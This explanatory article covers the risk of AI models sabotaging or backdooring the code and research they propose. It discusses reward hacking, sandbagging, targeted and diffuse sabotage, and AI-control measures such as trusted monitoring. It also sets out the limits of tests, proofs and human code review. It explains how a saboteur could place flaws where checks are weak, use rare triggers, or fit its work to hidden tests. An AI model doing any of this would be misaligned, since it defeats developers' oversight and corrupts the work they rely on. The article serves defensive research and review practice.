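# Sabotage and backdoors in code and research changes proposed by AI models

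## How proposal loops work and why the proposer may be distrusted

An AI model sabotages software or research when it makes a change that looks legitimate but is meant to cause harm or a false result. This became a practical concern once language models began to write much of the code that technology companies run and to carry out some of the experiments that AI developers use to make decisions. People still approve a good deal of this work before it takes effect, with help from automated tests and other models. How much that approval can be trusted depends on how likely a model is to attempt sabotage and how well the checks work against a model that is trying to evade them.

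The *proposer* is the model that suggests changes. It usually works in a *proposal loop*, a cycle in which the model proposes changes, checks filter them, and the next proposals build on the accepted ones.

### One turn of the loop

Each turn of the loop begins with the current version of the code and a goal, such as a bug to fix, a score to improve or a question to answer. The proposer reads both and writes a change. Software then runs the changed code against a set of tests, which return a pass, a fail or a score such as running time. A reviewer (a person, another model or both) reads the change and accepts or rejects it. An accepted change is added to the code, and the next turn starts from the updated version. If the change is rejected, the proposer tries again, often with access to the test output or the reviewer's comments.

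Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, describes a miniature proposal loop that the company runs on each Claude model it releases. Claude receives code that trains a small AI model and must make it run as fast as possible while still passing the same correctness checks. Claude rewrites the code, runs it, times it and repeats. Claude Opus 4 averaged a speedup of about 3 times in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview reached about 52 times in April 2026. A skilled human researcher would need four to eight hours to reach 4 times. Anthropic warns against reading these figures as real-world training speedups, since they depend heavily on how much room for improvement the starting code leaves. The example is more useful for its division of labour, in which people fix the goal and the checks in advance and the model does everything in between. The loop has no reviewer, so only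 the checks can catch a bad change.

The last step of the turn makes trust cumulative, because a flaw that gets through once stays in the material that every later turn builds on. Later proposals may come to depend on the flaw.

### Coding agents, program search and automated experiments

In the most common form of the loop, a coding agent (a model that edits files and runs commands by itself over many steps) opens a *pull request*, a proposed code change submitted for review before it joins a shared codebase. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), the company's assessment of the dangers from Mythos Preview, describes how pull requests to Anthropic's shared codebases are checked. Human reviewers read them, and a Claude model looks for common errors, obvious security holes and mismatches between a change's stated purpose and its actual effects. In April 2026, that model was built on the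 older Claude Opus 4.6. Where appropriate, automatic tests confirm that new infrastructure code has not broken a security rule, such as one that prevents two machines from exchanging traffic. The large majority of nontrivial code for model development and infrastructure goes through these shared codebases, but only some of the research code does.

Evolutionary program search runs most turns of the proposal loop without people. The best-known example is AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in May 2025. It kept a store of programs with their scores, asked Gemini models to improve some of the better ones, scored the results with an automatic evaluator and added the promising ones to the store. People wrote the evaluator at the start and looked at the best programs at the end. The method needs a problem whose answers a program can score, and during the search the evaluator is the only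 check on proposed changes.

The newest proposal loops use agents that design and run experiments. In April 2026 Anthropic published a project in which Claude agents worked on an open problem in AI safety, which is roughly whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The agents proposed hypotheses, tested them, shared findings with other agents working in parallel, and tried again. The score was the share they closed of the gap between the weak supervisor's performance alone and the strong model's performance after training on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23% of the gap in roughly a week. The agents closed 97% over 800 cumulative hours, at a computing cost of about $18,000. Humans chose the problem and wrote the scoring rubric, and Anthropic adds that the result did not transfer cleanly to production-scale models.

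Anthropic has tried using automated researchers to reduce alignment failures (behaviour that departs from what the developers intended) through post-training, the later stage of training that shapes a model's conduct. It cautioned that the work may have degraded important capabilities it did not measure, and that its behavioural tests are only proxies for real-world misbehaviour. People often accept a conclusion from a research loop, such as "this method works", and can base months of later work on it without any review step like a pull request.

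### How much of the code models write

By Anthropic's count, Claude wrote more than 80% of the code merged into the company's codebase in May 2026, up from low single digits before February 2025. The count covers lines merged to production that Anthropic can attribute to Claude. Anthropic's leaders had earlier given a public estimate of 90% or more, which includes scripts and experimental code.

A newer figure, from the company's filing for a stock-market listing, is that Claude wrote more than 90% of contributions to the codebase in September 2026, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic's internal Claude usage value exceeds monthly employee costs*. But the prospectus does not define a contribution, as Infobae's *Claude escribió más del 90% del código de Anthropic en septiembre* (2026) pointed out, or make clear how much of the generated code reaches production without human edits. The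 increase from 80% to 90% may therefore partly reflect a different way of counting.

Google's chief executive, Pichai (2026), wrote in *Cloud Next ‘26* in April that 75% of all new code at Google was "AI-generated and approved by engineers", up from 50% the previous autumn. He did not explain how the code was counted.

Both companies report these numbers themselves, and both sell the tools that the numbers make look good. Anthropic concedes in its prospectus that no third party has independently verified several of its operating metrics. But even if the true figures are much lower, models write a large part of the new code at both companies. The volume of code has also grown faster than human attention. By Anthropic's own count, its daily code per engineer in the third quarter of 2026 was more than 45 times the 2024 average.

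### Error, reward hacking and sabotage

A harmful change may be an honest error rather than sabotage, if the proposer attempted the task and got it wrong. It may also result from *reward hacking*, which means raising the score without doing the task. The standard example is a program with the expected test answers written into it, so it passes the tests but does not work. Reward hacking arises because developers train models by rewarding high scores, and when a high score does not require doing the task, training can reward the wrong behavior. Anthropic screens its training environments for such flaws before use. It found and fixed numerous problems in the environments for Mythos Preview but missed some.

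Mistakes, reward hacking and sabotage have different definitions but are hard to tell apart in a finished change. For example, an agent might compare two training methods with a script that lets some of the test questions into the training data for one of them, making that method look better than it is. If the agent overlooked the overlap, it made a common machine learning mistake. If training had taught it that such overlaps bring higher scores, it hacked its reward. If it let the questions in so that the developers would adopt the worse method, it sabotaged their research. The script and the false result could be identical in all three cases.

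The evidence that would settle whether a flaw in a proposed change is deliberate lies outside the change, in the reasoning the model wrote while working, its conduct on similar tasks, or a tendency for its errors to fall where they do the most damage. The written reasoning may be missing when reviewers need it. Anthropic notes that low-level *sandbagging* (deliberately performing poorly) is simple enough that a model probably doesn't need to write out its reasoning, and that the resulting actions may look like innocent errors.

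The right response to a bad script is to reject it whatever the cause, but the cause matters a great deal for predicting what a reviewer will miss. Honest errors tend to occur where the work is difficult, whether or not anyone is checking there. Reward hacks are most common where the scoring is loose. A capable saboteur could choose where to put a flaw, and would have reason to pick a spot where the checks are weak. For that reason alone, a reviewer with a good record of catching mistakes may do worse against sabotage.

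Sabotage itself takes several forms, which differ in how they do their damage:

- A *backdoor* is hidden behaviour in code or in a model that appears only under a particular condition, the *trigger*. Until the trigger occurs, the program or model behaves normally. In code, the effect might be a way into a system for whoever knows the condition. In a model, it might be the pursuit of some other goal in certain predictable circumstances.
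- *Targeted sabotage* consists of a few well-chosen harmful changes, each of which matters by itself. A costly bug in an important system would count, and so would tampering that reverses the outcome of a key experiment. Anthropic has in mind actions that would look fairly clearly wrong to anyone who observed them directly, but that are rare enough to escape notice.
- *Diffuse sabotage* consists of many small acts of poor work whose harm lies in their sum. Anthropic's examples include buggy or needlessly slow code, time spent on unpromising ideas, and false answers to small questions such as what is causing a bug. Any single act is trivial and deniable. To do serious damage the proposer has to repeat such acts very often, and yet not so often that its work looks suspiciously worse than its work elsewhere.

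These forms of sabotage can overlap, since a single well-placed backdoor is also targeted sabotage, but they require different evidence. One careful reading could expose a targeted change, while diffuse sabotage may show only in a comparison across hundreds of tasks.

Developers' own risk assessments define sabotage somewhat more broadly. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, quotes Anthropic's definition of sabotage risk as the "risk of autonomous actions that contribute significantly to later catastrophic outcomes", which does not mention intent. The April assessment of Mythos Preview excludes honest mistakes and misuse by people, but includes harm that arises as a side effect of misaligned conduct. It considers, for example, a model that works around a security restriction to finish its task and leaves a permanent vulnerability behind. The company's ratings cover such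 a case, although it is not sabotage under the narrower definition used here because the model did not intend the harm.

### Planning for a hostile proposer

A model could acquire a motive or habit its developers did not intend in several ways. Training can reward bad behaviour directly, or reward a narrow misbehaviour that then spreads to other situations. Habits from the first stage of training, on large amounts of text, can survive the later stages. An outsider, or in principle an earlier model, can tamper with the training data. Testing before release reduces the uncertainty about whether any of this has happened, but does not remove it. Anthropic says that an assessment generally cannot cover the full range of situations a model will meet. It expects narrowly targeted bad behaviour, such as a backdoor planted through the training data, to be especially hard to catch.

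Some caution also comes from experiments. Lynch, Hughes and colleagues describe scenarios in which agents covertly changed code, though these were contrived and give little indication of how often this would happen in ordinary work. In August 2026 Anthropic raised its rating of misalignment risk in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low". According to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026), the company thought its arguments would probably still support the lower rating but chose the higher one because of uncertainty. Infobae's *Claude ya programa más del 90% del código de Anthropic* (2026) reported that Anthropic said in its listing documents that it does not expect to be able to use Claude safely to build successive generations of frontier models fully autonomously, without meaningful human oversight or understanding.

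None of this establishes that any particular proposer is a saboteur. The approach that researchers call *AI control* does not need it to. Anthropic's assessment begins from the observation that a model must attempt a harmful action, and the action must succeed, before harm follows. In symbols,

P(harm) = P(attempt) × P(success, given an attempt).

Researchers can study a model's *propensity*, meaning how often it attempts sabotage. In control research, they instead assume for planning purposes that the model will attempt it, and they examine whether the checks would stop it. Organisations already treat people this way. At Anthropic, a second employee has to approve requests for access to model weights, the files that contain a trained model, and this rule doesn't imply that the employee making the request is suspected of anything.

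An *untrusted model* is one that cannot be assumed to have good intentions, whether or not it is actually misaligned. A *trusted model* is one judged unlikely to sabotage, usually because it is weaker or better tested than the proposer. A weaker model is easier to trust, but it may not understand what a stronger proposer has written. Trust also comes in degrees. METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe through misaligned actions by Opus 4.6 was very low but not negligible, though it found several of the supporting claims weak without further analysis and experiments.

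Several arrangements check or change proposals before they reach the codebase. In *trusted monitoring*, a trusted model rates how suspicious each proposal is so that people can examine the most suspicious ones. In *trusted editing*, a trusted model rewrites a suspicious proposal and tries to keep the useful part. In *resampling*, the untrusted model produces the change again, and the system uses the additional versions to judge or replace the original.

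If no current model is trying to sabotage anything, effort spent guarding against sabotage could have gone into the errors and reward hacks that certainly occur. Much of that effort also helps catch errors, since a reviewer who looks hard for a planted flaw will find some accidental ones too. Whether the rest is justified depends on how much harm a missed attempt would do and how many harmless changes people must re-examine to stop it.

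### Catch rate, false-alarm rate and base rate

The *catch rate* of a check is the share of harmful changes that it detects. The *false-alarm rate* is the share of harmless changes that it flags. The *base rate* is the share of all proposed changes that are harmful, and it does not depend on which check the developer uses.

If 10 of 1,000 proposals are harmful, a base rate of 1%, a check with a catch rate of 80% and a false-alarm rate of 10% flags 8 of the harmful changes and 99 of the 990 harmless ones. People then have 107 flagged changes to examine, about 13 for every real problem caught, and 2 harmful changes go through among the 893 that were not flagged. If only 1 proposal in 1,000 is harmful, the same check still produces about 100 flags, and on average fewer than one in a hundred is correct. Most alarms are false when harm is rare, even though the check is as accurate as before, and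 reviewers who see mostly false alarms may stop taking them seriously.

Anthropic studied the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai, its public chat service, and found that an automated Claude review of every change would have caught roughly a third of them before they reached production. These bugs were a difficult sample because they had already passed the checks in place at the time. However, Anthropic presents them as engineers' mistakes, which are easier to catch than bugs someone has tried to hide. Anthropic gave no false-alarm rate, so it is unclear how many harmless changes its engineers would have had to re-examine to catch that third.

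## What automatic tests and proofs can establish

An automatic test runs the changed program on some input and checks whether the output matches the right answer or meets a required condition. Tests take little effort to run, so a developer can run thousands of them on every change. A pass is evidence that a flaw is absent, and the strength of that evidence depends mainly on how often the flaw would affect the output.

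### Tests on sampled inputs

Suppose a change contains a flaw that causes wrong behaviour on a fraction e of all inputs, and the tester picks each test input at random. One test misses the flaw with probability 1 − e. The chance that n independent tests all miss it is

P(all n tests miss) = (1 − e)^n.

| Random tests | Flaw on 1% of inputs | Flaw on one input in a billion |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 37% | 99.99999% |
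| 1,000 | 0.004% | 99.9999% |
| 1 million | practically 0 | 99.9% |
| 3 billion | practically 0 | 5% |

Running 459 tests brings the chance of missing the common flaw below 1%. A machine that runs a thousand tests per second would need about five weeks to bring the chance of missing the rare one down to 5%.

The same formula implies that if n random tests all pass, the tester can be 95% confident that e is below roughly 3/n, so a thousand passes suggest that the flaw, if there is one, affects fewer than 0.3% of inputs. This is often good enough for accidental errors, because a fault that rarely appears in testing will rarely appear in use either. But someone who knows a backdoor's trigger can supply it at will, so the trigger's rarity among random inputs is almost no guide to how often the harm will occur.

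A trigger can also be far rarer than one in a billion. A function that takes two 32-bit numbers has about 1.8 × 10^19 possible inputs, and a machine running a billion tests per second would need nearly 600 years to try them all. Passing tests is therefore evidence against common faults, but it provides almost no evidence against rare triggers.

Engineers write tests for the cases they think of, not for a random sample of inputs. Some of these tests are better than random ones because they cover places where programs often break. Developers can also record which lines ran during testing. A new line that no test reached is a good reason to look closer, but a line that ran correctly in every test can still fail on a value the tests didn't try.

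Automatic tests are less reliable when a model proposes changes in a loop, because it tries again after each rejection. If each flawed proposal has a 1% chance of passing a fresh set of tests, the chance that at least one of 100 passes is about 63%.

### Held-out tests and invariant tests

The formula assumes that the flaw does not depend on which test inputs the tester picked. A proposer that can read the tests breaks this assumption, as in the reward hack from the previous section, where a program contains the expected answers. *Held-out tests*, which the proposer cannot see, catch programs that work only on the visible cases. In research, they catch methods that look good only on the data used to develop them.

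Held-out tests become less reliable with repeated use. Each pass or fail result returned to the proposer reveals some information about the hidden inputs, and ten results can distinguish 1,024 possibilities. Over a long search, a proposer can fit its work to hidden tests without reading them. The usual remedy is to reserve a final set of tests and run it once, after the search ends. Keeping tests hidden does not help detect rare triggers, however, because a hidden test is no more likely than a visible random one to use a one-in-a-billion input.

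An *invariant test* checks that a forbidden state stays impossible. In accounting software, the rule might be that debits always equal credits. In a company network, it might be that a machine holding secret data can never reach the public internet. Anthropic's rule about which machines may exchange traffic is of this type. The tester only needs to know what must never happen, not the right output for any input.

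Some invariants can be checked completely. A network of 1,000 machines has 499,500 pairs, and a program can check the connection rules for every pair after each proposed change. The missed-trigger formula does not apply because nothing is sampled. Other invariants depend on what a program does while running. For these, the developer can leave the check on in daily use and stop the program when it breaks the rule, so the check is still running if a trigger arrives.

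An invariant test covers only the states that somebody thought to forbid. It also has to be stored where the model proposing a change cannot edit it, because otherwise a change that removes both a protection and the test that checks for it would pass.

### Checking an answer without trusting its author

For some problems, checking an answer is much easier than finding it. Anyone can confirm the factors of a large number by multiplying them, regardless of how they were found or what the finder intended. Manuel Blum and Sampath Kannan turned this observation into a general theory in *Designing Programs That Check Their Work* (1989).

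Their *program checker* works as follows. Let f be the function that someone wants to compute, and P a program that supposedly computes it. The checker receives P, an input x and a number k that sets how sure it has to be. It may run P on x and on any other inputs it chooses, and it must meet two conditions:

- If P is correct on every input, the checker accepts with probability at least 1 − 2^-k.
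- If P gives a wrong answer on x, the checker rejects with probability at least 1 − 2^-k.

When the program P computes the function f correctly on input x but fails on some other input, the checker may either accept the result or report a bug. Blum and Kannan also required the checker's own work to take much less time than computing f. Without this rule, a checker could be a second copy of the program, perhaps with the same flaw.

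One of their examples shows how a checker can catch a false "no". Two networks of points and lines are *isomorphic* if relabelling the points of one produces the other. Suppose P claims that two networks are not isomorphic. The checker flips a coin to choose one of them, shuffles its labels and asks P whether the shuffled copy is isomorphic to the first network. If the claim is true, a correct P will answer yes when the coin chose the first network and no when it chose the second. If the claim is false, the shuffled copy looks the same whichever network the coin chose, so P can only guess. P then has a one-half chance of giving the expected answer in each round, and passes k rounds with probability 2^-k.

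The best-known check of this kind dates from the 1970s, when the Latvian computer scientist Rūsiņš Freivalds found a fast way to test whether a matrix C is the product of two matrices A and B. The checker picks a random vector r, with each entry 0 or 1, and compares A(Br) with Cr. If C = AB, the two always agree.

Take A with rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and B with rows (5, 6) and (7, 8). The true product has rows (19, 22) and (43, 50). Suppose a proposer returns a matrix C with rows (19, 22) and (43, 51), which is wrong in the last entry. There are four possible choices of r:

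| r | A(Br) | Cr | Error caught? |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | no |
| (1, 0) | (19, 43) | (19, 43) | no |
| (0, 1) | (22, 50) | (22, 51) | yes |
| (1, 1) | (41, 93) | (41, 94) | yes |

The check catches the error for two of the four vectors, and for any wrong matrix it catches the error for at least half of the possible vectors. Let D = AB − C. If C is wrong, D has at least one nonzero entry, say in row i and column j. If the other entries of r stay fixed, changing the j-th entry from 0 to 1 changes the i-th entry of Dr by a nonzero amount, so at most one of the two values can make it zero. The check therefore misses the error with probability at most 1/2. Each repetition uses a new, independent random vector, so k repetitions all miss the error with probability at most 2^-k. Twenty repetitions bring this below one in a million.

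Multiplying two 10,000 × 10,000 matrices by the schoolbook method takes about 10^12 multiplications. Twenty rounds of Freivalds' check take about 6 × 10^9 operations, less than 1% as many.

This guarantee is much stronger than the one that sampled tests give, because the randomness is in the checker's choices instead of in the inputs. The bound of 2^-k holds for the worst possible wrong answer, including one that a saboteur chose with care, so long as the saboteur cannot predict r. And a developer who checks every answer as it comes out doesn't need to worry about triggers, because a wrong answer that appears only once in a billion runs still has to pass the check on that run. (A related idea, the self-correcting program, goes further and repairs wrong answers.)

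Program checkers exist only for problems with a suitable structure, mostly in mathematics and algorithms. They also check only the program's answer. A program could return a correct matrix product while copying the data somewhere it should not go, so the developer still has to restrict what the program can access.

### Machine-checked proofs

A proof can cover every input at once. A *proof assistant* is a programming language for writing mathematics in a form that computers can check. Lean is the most widely used one in current AI work. The author writes a statement and then a proof in which each step follows from earlier ones by a fixed rule. A small program called the *kernel* checks each step and rejects the proof if any step fails.

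If the proof checker's kernel is sound and the proof passes, the statement is true, whether the author was honest, careless or hostile. A hostile author can still fail to deliver a proof, or prove something other than what people wanted.

Formal proof applies to software as well as to mathematics. Lean's chief architect, de Moura (2026), describes in *Lean* how a general-purpose AI model with no special training in proving theorems translated zlib, a widely used compression library, from C into Lean. The translation passed the library's test suite, and the model then proved the code correct for every possible input. De Moura had not expected such a result so soon. Formal proof used to be too laborious for most software. If models can now write the proofs, the main remaining work is deciding what to prove.

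Checking a proof replaces trust in the proposer with trust in the kernel, and kernels have had faults. According to Lean's release notes (2026), a July update fixed a soundness bug, a fault that can let a false proof through. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains that programmers have written versions of the kernel in several languages, and that a bug in one is unlikely to be present in another, so a cautious user would run more than one. The compiler that built the kernel also requires some trust, which is one reason to rebuild important software with a second compiler.

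Proof checkers can handle very long proofs. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a central unsolved problem about prime numbers, that he had found with Claude's help. The proof was about 17 million lines of Lean, far more than anyone could read. The next day the non-profit that develops Lean said it had run the code through the checker and had "full confidence" in the proof, according to Hindustan Times.

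Running such a check takes some care. In *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on Xena, a blog about Lean, the mathematician Kevin Buzzard says Anthropic asked him to look at 13 million lines of generated code that formalised a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. He put the code in a sandbox (an isolated environment) because generated code could in principle delete his files, but his computer ran out of memory. He would not comment on the result until he had seen the code compile, and Anthropic gave him access to a machine with 96 cores and 500 gigabytes of memory.

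### OpenAI's October 2026 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts from an unreleased model. Nobody suspects sabotage, but the release is a useful example because it made a large body of machine-written research public at once, some of it with machine-checked proofs and some without.

OpenAI had given the model roughly 4,000 problems, and The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reported that the papers fall into 372 families of related results. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* said that the company was including Lean versions of "many of the proofs" and would add more as it obtained them. About 42% of the main results had a Lean version, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). Buzzard uses a looser standard,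 counting papers with at least some Lean code, and puts their share at around 45%.

Several hundred of the manuscripts have no Lean proof, so an expert has to read them, as with any other unrefereed paper. OpenAI withdrew three of them within a day of releasing them. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reported that a sign error had invalidated an argument in one and a construction that the other two depended on. According to Xena, none of the three had been checked in Lean. OpenAI also revised 14 other manuscripts to fix problems with proofs, statements, hypotheses and citations, according to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems*.

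These numbers count only what people happened to find early on, so they are not an error rate, and the three withdrawals stem from a single mistake. That makes them weak evidence that the papers with Lean proofs are more reliable. How Lean's kernel checks proofs is a better reason to think so. According to Infobae, Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the results to be right or fixable but some proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones, and he worries about the more than half that have not been verified in Lean. OpenAI itself warned that some of the unverified ones could be faulty.

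The withdrawals also show on a small scale how errors accumulate in a proposal loop. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) pointed out in *On mass-produced math* that another manuscript in the release, on a version of Hilbert's tenth problem (whether an algorithm can decide if any given equation has a solution in fractions), relies on two other new results that nobody had confirmed. A complete Lean proof can't rely on an unconfirmed paper in this way, because it has to include a proof of everything it uses beyond the accepted axioms. Any part left unproved shows up as an extra assumption.

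Readers can skip most of the text in the manuscripts that have a complete Lean proof. One 199-page paper claims a major advance towards the Riemann hypothesis. Its formal statement is nine lines long and uses the definition of the zeta function from Lean's standard mathematical library, which leaves "little room for rigging", in the words of Leech and colleagues. To find out whether the theorem is true, a reader can read those nine lines and rely on Lean's kernel to check the proof.

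### When the formal statement is not what people meant

The kernel checks that the proof establishes the statement, but no kernel can check whether the statement matches what people intended. This limitation is called the *specification gap*.

Buzzard gives an example of a formal statement that differs from the intended one. A short piece of Lean code looks like Fermat's Last Theorem, which says that no three positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy a^n + b^n = c^n when n is three or more. But Lean's natural numbers include zero, so the formal version is false (take a, b and c all equal to zero). Lean still accepts it as a well-formed statement. This error is harmless because nobody can prove a false statement, and people would notice that the proof was missing. A statement that is true but weaker than the intended one is more dangerous, because it has a proof that Lean will accept.

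Such mismatches are common enough to matter. By Xena's count, around 38 of the 290 OpenAI theorems that come with Lean code (13%) have code that does not state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to settle Lech's conjecture, a question in algebra open since 1960, but the main theorem in its Lean code is a corollary from the same paper. OpenAI never claimed otherwise, and Buzzard guesses that it published before some formalisations were complete. But a reader who saw only that the paper "comes with Lean code" could easily conclude that the code proves the conjecture.

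A specialist can usually compare the two statements at a glance if the formal one is short. The comparison can be very slow if the formal statement uses concepts that the standard library does not yet define, because the reader must also check the new definitions. A recent formal statement of the Hodge conjecture, a famous problem in geometry, depends on more than 10,000 lines of such code. For the classification of finite simple groups, one of the longest theorems in mathematics, the company Axiom's formal statement depends on about 5,600 lines of essential definitions in a library written by AI. Buzzard had met nobody who claimed to have checked all of those definitions carefully. In October Leech and colleagues wrote that no one had yet confirmed that OpenAI's formal statements matched the originals. A month later Buzzard said that this work was still incomplete for many of the papers,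 though he had no reason to expect failures.

A dispute over OpenAI's claim about Yang–Mills theory, which underlies much of particle physics, involves this kind of mismatch. OpenAI said its work included a proof that the theory exists, which is part of one of the Millennium Prize problems. Woit (2026), in *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt*, objects that the Lean code proves only a weak form of existence, which the official problem description excludes unless the solver also proves further properties. Woit is a harsh critic of the whole announcement, but if he is right, the headline claim would be misleading even if every kernel accepted the proof.

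A paper's written argument can also differ from the Lean proof that comes with it. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation*, found that the two do not correspond in OpenAI's solution to the Navier–Stokes problem about fluid flow. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*, Hansen nevertheless thinks that the Lean code describes a solution, and OpenAI says its models may have produced two distinct proofs. The theorem may well be true, but anyone who wants to reuse the method in the paper would be relying on an argument that Lean has not checked.

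Bastounis and colleagues also argue that no algorithm can translate mathematical prose faithfully in every case, and that the task is harder, in a precise sense, than deciding whether an arbitrary program will ever stop. This claim concerns the worst case, and a person can easily compare many statements with their translations. But it is a reason not to leave the comparison entirely to another program. When the research organisation Epoch AI built a set of 68 problems for testing models, it took 50 formal statements from an existing Google project and had an AI write the other 18. The AI-written statements were fairly simple and passed a first review, but Epoch warned that they might contain errors.

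If the proposer writes both the formal statement and the proof, the kernel confirms only that the proof proves the statement. A developer who distrusts the proposer should therefore have people write the statement themselves, or read it as suspiciously as they would otherwise have read the whole proof.

### Code and research without a complete specification

Mathematicians usually know what they want to prove, but engineers often have no complete description of what their software should do. For example, a natural specification for a compression library is that decompressing a compressed file returns the original, but a program that leaves every file unchanged also meets it. No method can shrink every file, so a requirement that the output be smaller would have to specify which files and by how much. The specification would also need to cover speed, memory use and safe handling of damaged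 files. For a billing system or a chat service, much of the specification is unwritten and known only to the people who use it.

Developers can prove specific properties of a program without proving the whole program correct. For example, they might prove that it never reads memory outside its allotted area, or that no request reaches a database without passing the login check. Each proof rules out one class of harm for every input, including any trigger, but other harms need other checks. Proofs are most useful for the parts of the code where a single flaw would do the most damage, and these parts are often small.

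Proofs can establish less about empirical research. "This training method gives better models" is a claim about what happens when people run the method, so it can't be proved mathematically. A proof could establish that a script calculates an average correctly, but not that the input numbers came from the experiment described or that the experiment measured the right thing. In the earlier example of test questions that leak into the training data, a program can search for exact copies, which would be a useful invariant test. Reworded copies are harder to find because nobody has a complete definition of when two questions are the same. No proof about the scoring program would have shown that the result of Anthropic's automated researchers would not transfer cleanly to larger models.

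Trained models are even harder to check, because they consist of billions of numerical parameters with no line-by-line logic to read, and their developers have no formal statement of how they should behave. Shafi Goldwasser and co-authors proved in 2022 that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, some backdoors in trained models cannot be detected by any efficient method. If a proposal includes a newly trained model, testing the model therefore can't rule out a backdoor, and the developer has to examine where it came from, including the data and code that produced it.

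## How reliably reviewers find flaws in proposed code

Tests and proofs can check only part of a proposed change, so reviewers have to judge the rest by reading it. The number of flaws they find varies greatly with the type of flaw and how closely they read.

### What reviewers see and what they have to infer

The reviewer of a pull request sees a *diff* (the changed lines set against the old version), a written description and the results of the automatic tests. The reviewer can also open the rest of the codebase, but has to choose which parts to read. The reviewer must then work out why the author made the change, how it will interact with code outside the diff, and which situations the tests left out.

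A model that proposes a code change has often also written its description and some of its tests. A reviewer who checks the code against the description is then comparing two things from the same untrusted source.

When a person wrote the code, reviewers also consider what they know about the author, such as past work on the project or familiarity with that part of the code. Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026) point out in *Plausible Is Not Enough* that these signals are less direct when a model wrote the code, because the person who submits it may not understand it. Even a good track record would be weak evidence against targeted sabotage, because a model that planned one harmful change among thousands would have a good record until it made that change.

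The diff also doesn't show what else an agent did while writing the code, which could include deleting data or reading a file of passwords. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents, and about half said they carefully reviewed most or all of the generated code. Yet 61% of these careful reviewers often approved at least one type of agent action, such as running a privileged command or reading sensitive files, without close review. So did 67% of the other developers, a difference that could easily be chance. Only 20% of all respondents logged or audited their agents' actions.

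### Experiments with human reviewers

Researchers can measure what share of flaws reviewers catch only if they already know the flaws in the code. For *An Empirical Study on the Effectiveness of Security Code Review* (2013), Edmundson, Holtkamp and colleagues hired 30 developers to review a web application with seven known vulnerabilities (flaws that an attacker could exploit). None of the developers found all seven, and those with more experience were not reliably more accurate.

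Developers who reported more of the real vulnerabilities also tended to report more false ones. This suggests that they differed in how readily they voiced suspicions as well as in skill. A manager could probably get such a team to catch more vulnerabilities by asking them to report every doubt, but they would also raise more false alarms.

Braz, Fregnan and colleagues (2021), in *Why Don't Developers Detect Improper Input Validation?*, ran a larger experiment with 146 participants, 105 of whom had at least three years of professional experience. Each reviewed a change of about 140 lines to a program that manages employees' holidays. The change contained one of two vulnerabilities, assigned at random, and in both cases the program failed to check something that a user typed in:

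- In the *SQL injection* version, the program put the user's text directly into a database query, so an attacker could type text that the database would treat as part of the command. This is one of the best-known flaws in software and a standard textbook example.
- In the *unchecked quantity* version, the program accepted a number without checking its range, and a user could gain from entering a negative one.

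The participants did not know the study was about security. After the first review, the researchers told them the code contained a vulnerability, without saying which kind, and invited those who had missed it to look again.

| Flaw | Reviewers | Found in first review | Found after the warning | Never found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQL injection | 80 | 52 (65%) | 13 | 15 (19%) |
| Unchecked quantity | 66 | 14 (21%) | 7 | 45 (68%) |

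Reviewers were three times as likely to find the famous flaw as the other one, even though the two have the same root cause and similar remedies, and the changed lines contained everything needed to spot either. The catch rate for human review therefore depends on the flaw, even within one group of people reading almost the same code.

The warning helped reviewers find both flaws, but it helped much more with SQL injection. Many of the reviewers who found the SQL injection on the second attempt said they had needed a reminder to think about security. They knew this type of flaw but had been looking for something else. This explains little about the unchecked quantity, which 45 of 66 reviewers failed to find even when they knew that something was wrong.

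These participants were volunteers reading unfamiliar code, and only about half of them found an ordinary bug the researchers had also planted. Engineers responsible for their own codebase might do better. But the change was short, and the warning was true for every participant. A company that told its engineers to suspect sabotage in every change would be wrong nearly every time. The experiment did not measure how many false reports such an instruction would produce, or how long engineers would keep taking it seriously.

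In an experiment by Singh and colleagues, which Rahman and colleagues summarise, 385 developers decided whether to accept a code revision. They accepted more incorrect revisions when the code was more complex. Telling them that an AI had written the revision made no clear difference.

### How often people review AI-written changes

The rate at which reviewers catch flaws applies only to changes that somebody reads. In the open-source projects that *On Autopilot?* (2026) examined, 79.0% of the merged pull requests that people produced with AI help received no review or comment from anyone other than the contributor.

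*3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (Agarwal, Miller and colleagues, 2026) reports that in mid-2025, more than half of merged pull requests written by coding agents had no human review. By early 2026 the share had fallen towards 14%, about the same as for human-written pull requests.

Much of the gap between these figures probably comes from differences in who counts as a reviewer. *On Autopilot?* excludes the contributor. Agarwal and colleagues found that for 40.1% of agent-written pull requests, the developer who had invoked the agent was the only person who examined the code. The comparable figure for human-written pull requests was 21.5%. People review agents' work more often than human work if that developer counts as an independent reviewer, but less often if the developer counts as the author.

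Whether to count the developer who requested a change as one of its reviewers depends on the risk. They are a poor judge of ordinary bugs, because they want the change finished and may share the agent's misunderstanding of the task. Their reading does count as a check against sabotage by the model, because they are not the suspect and they know better than anyone what they asked for. But it is still only one reading, and they have a reason to do it quickly.

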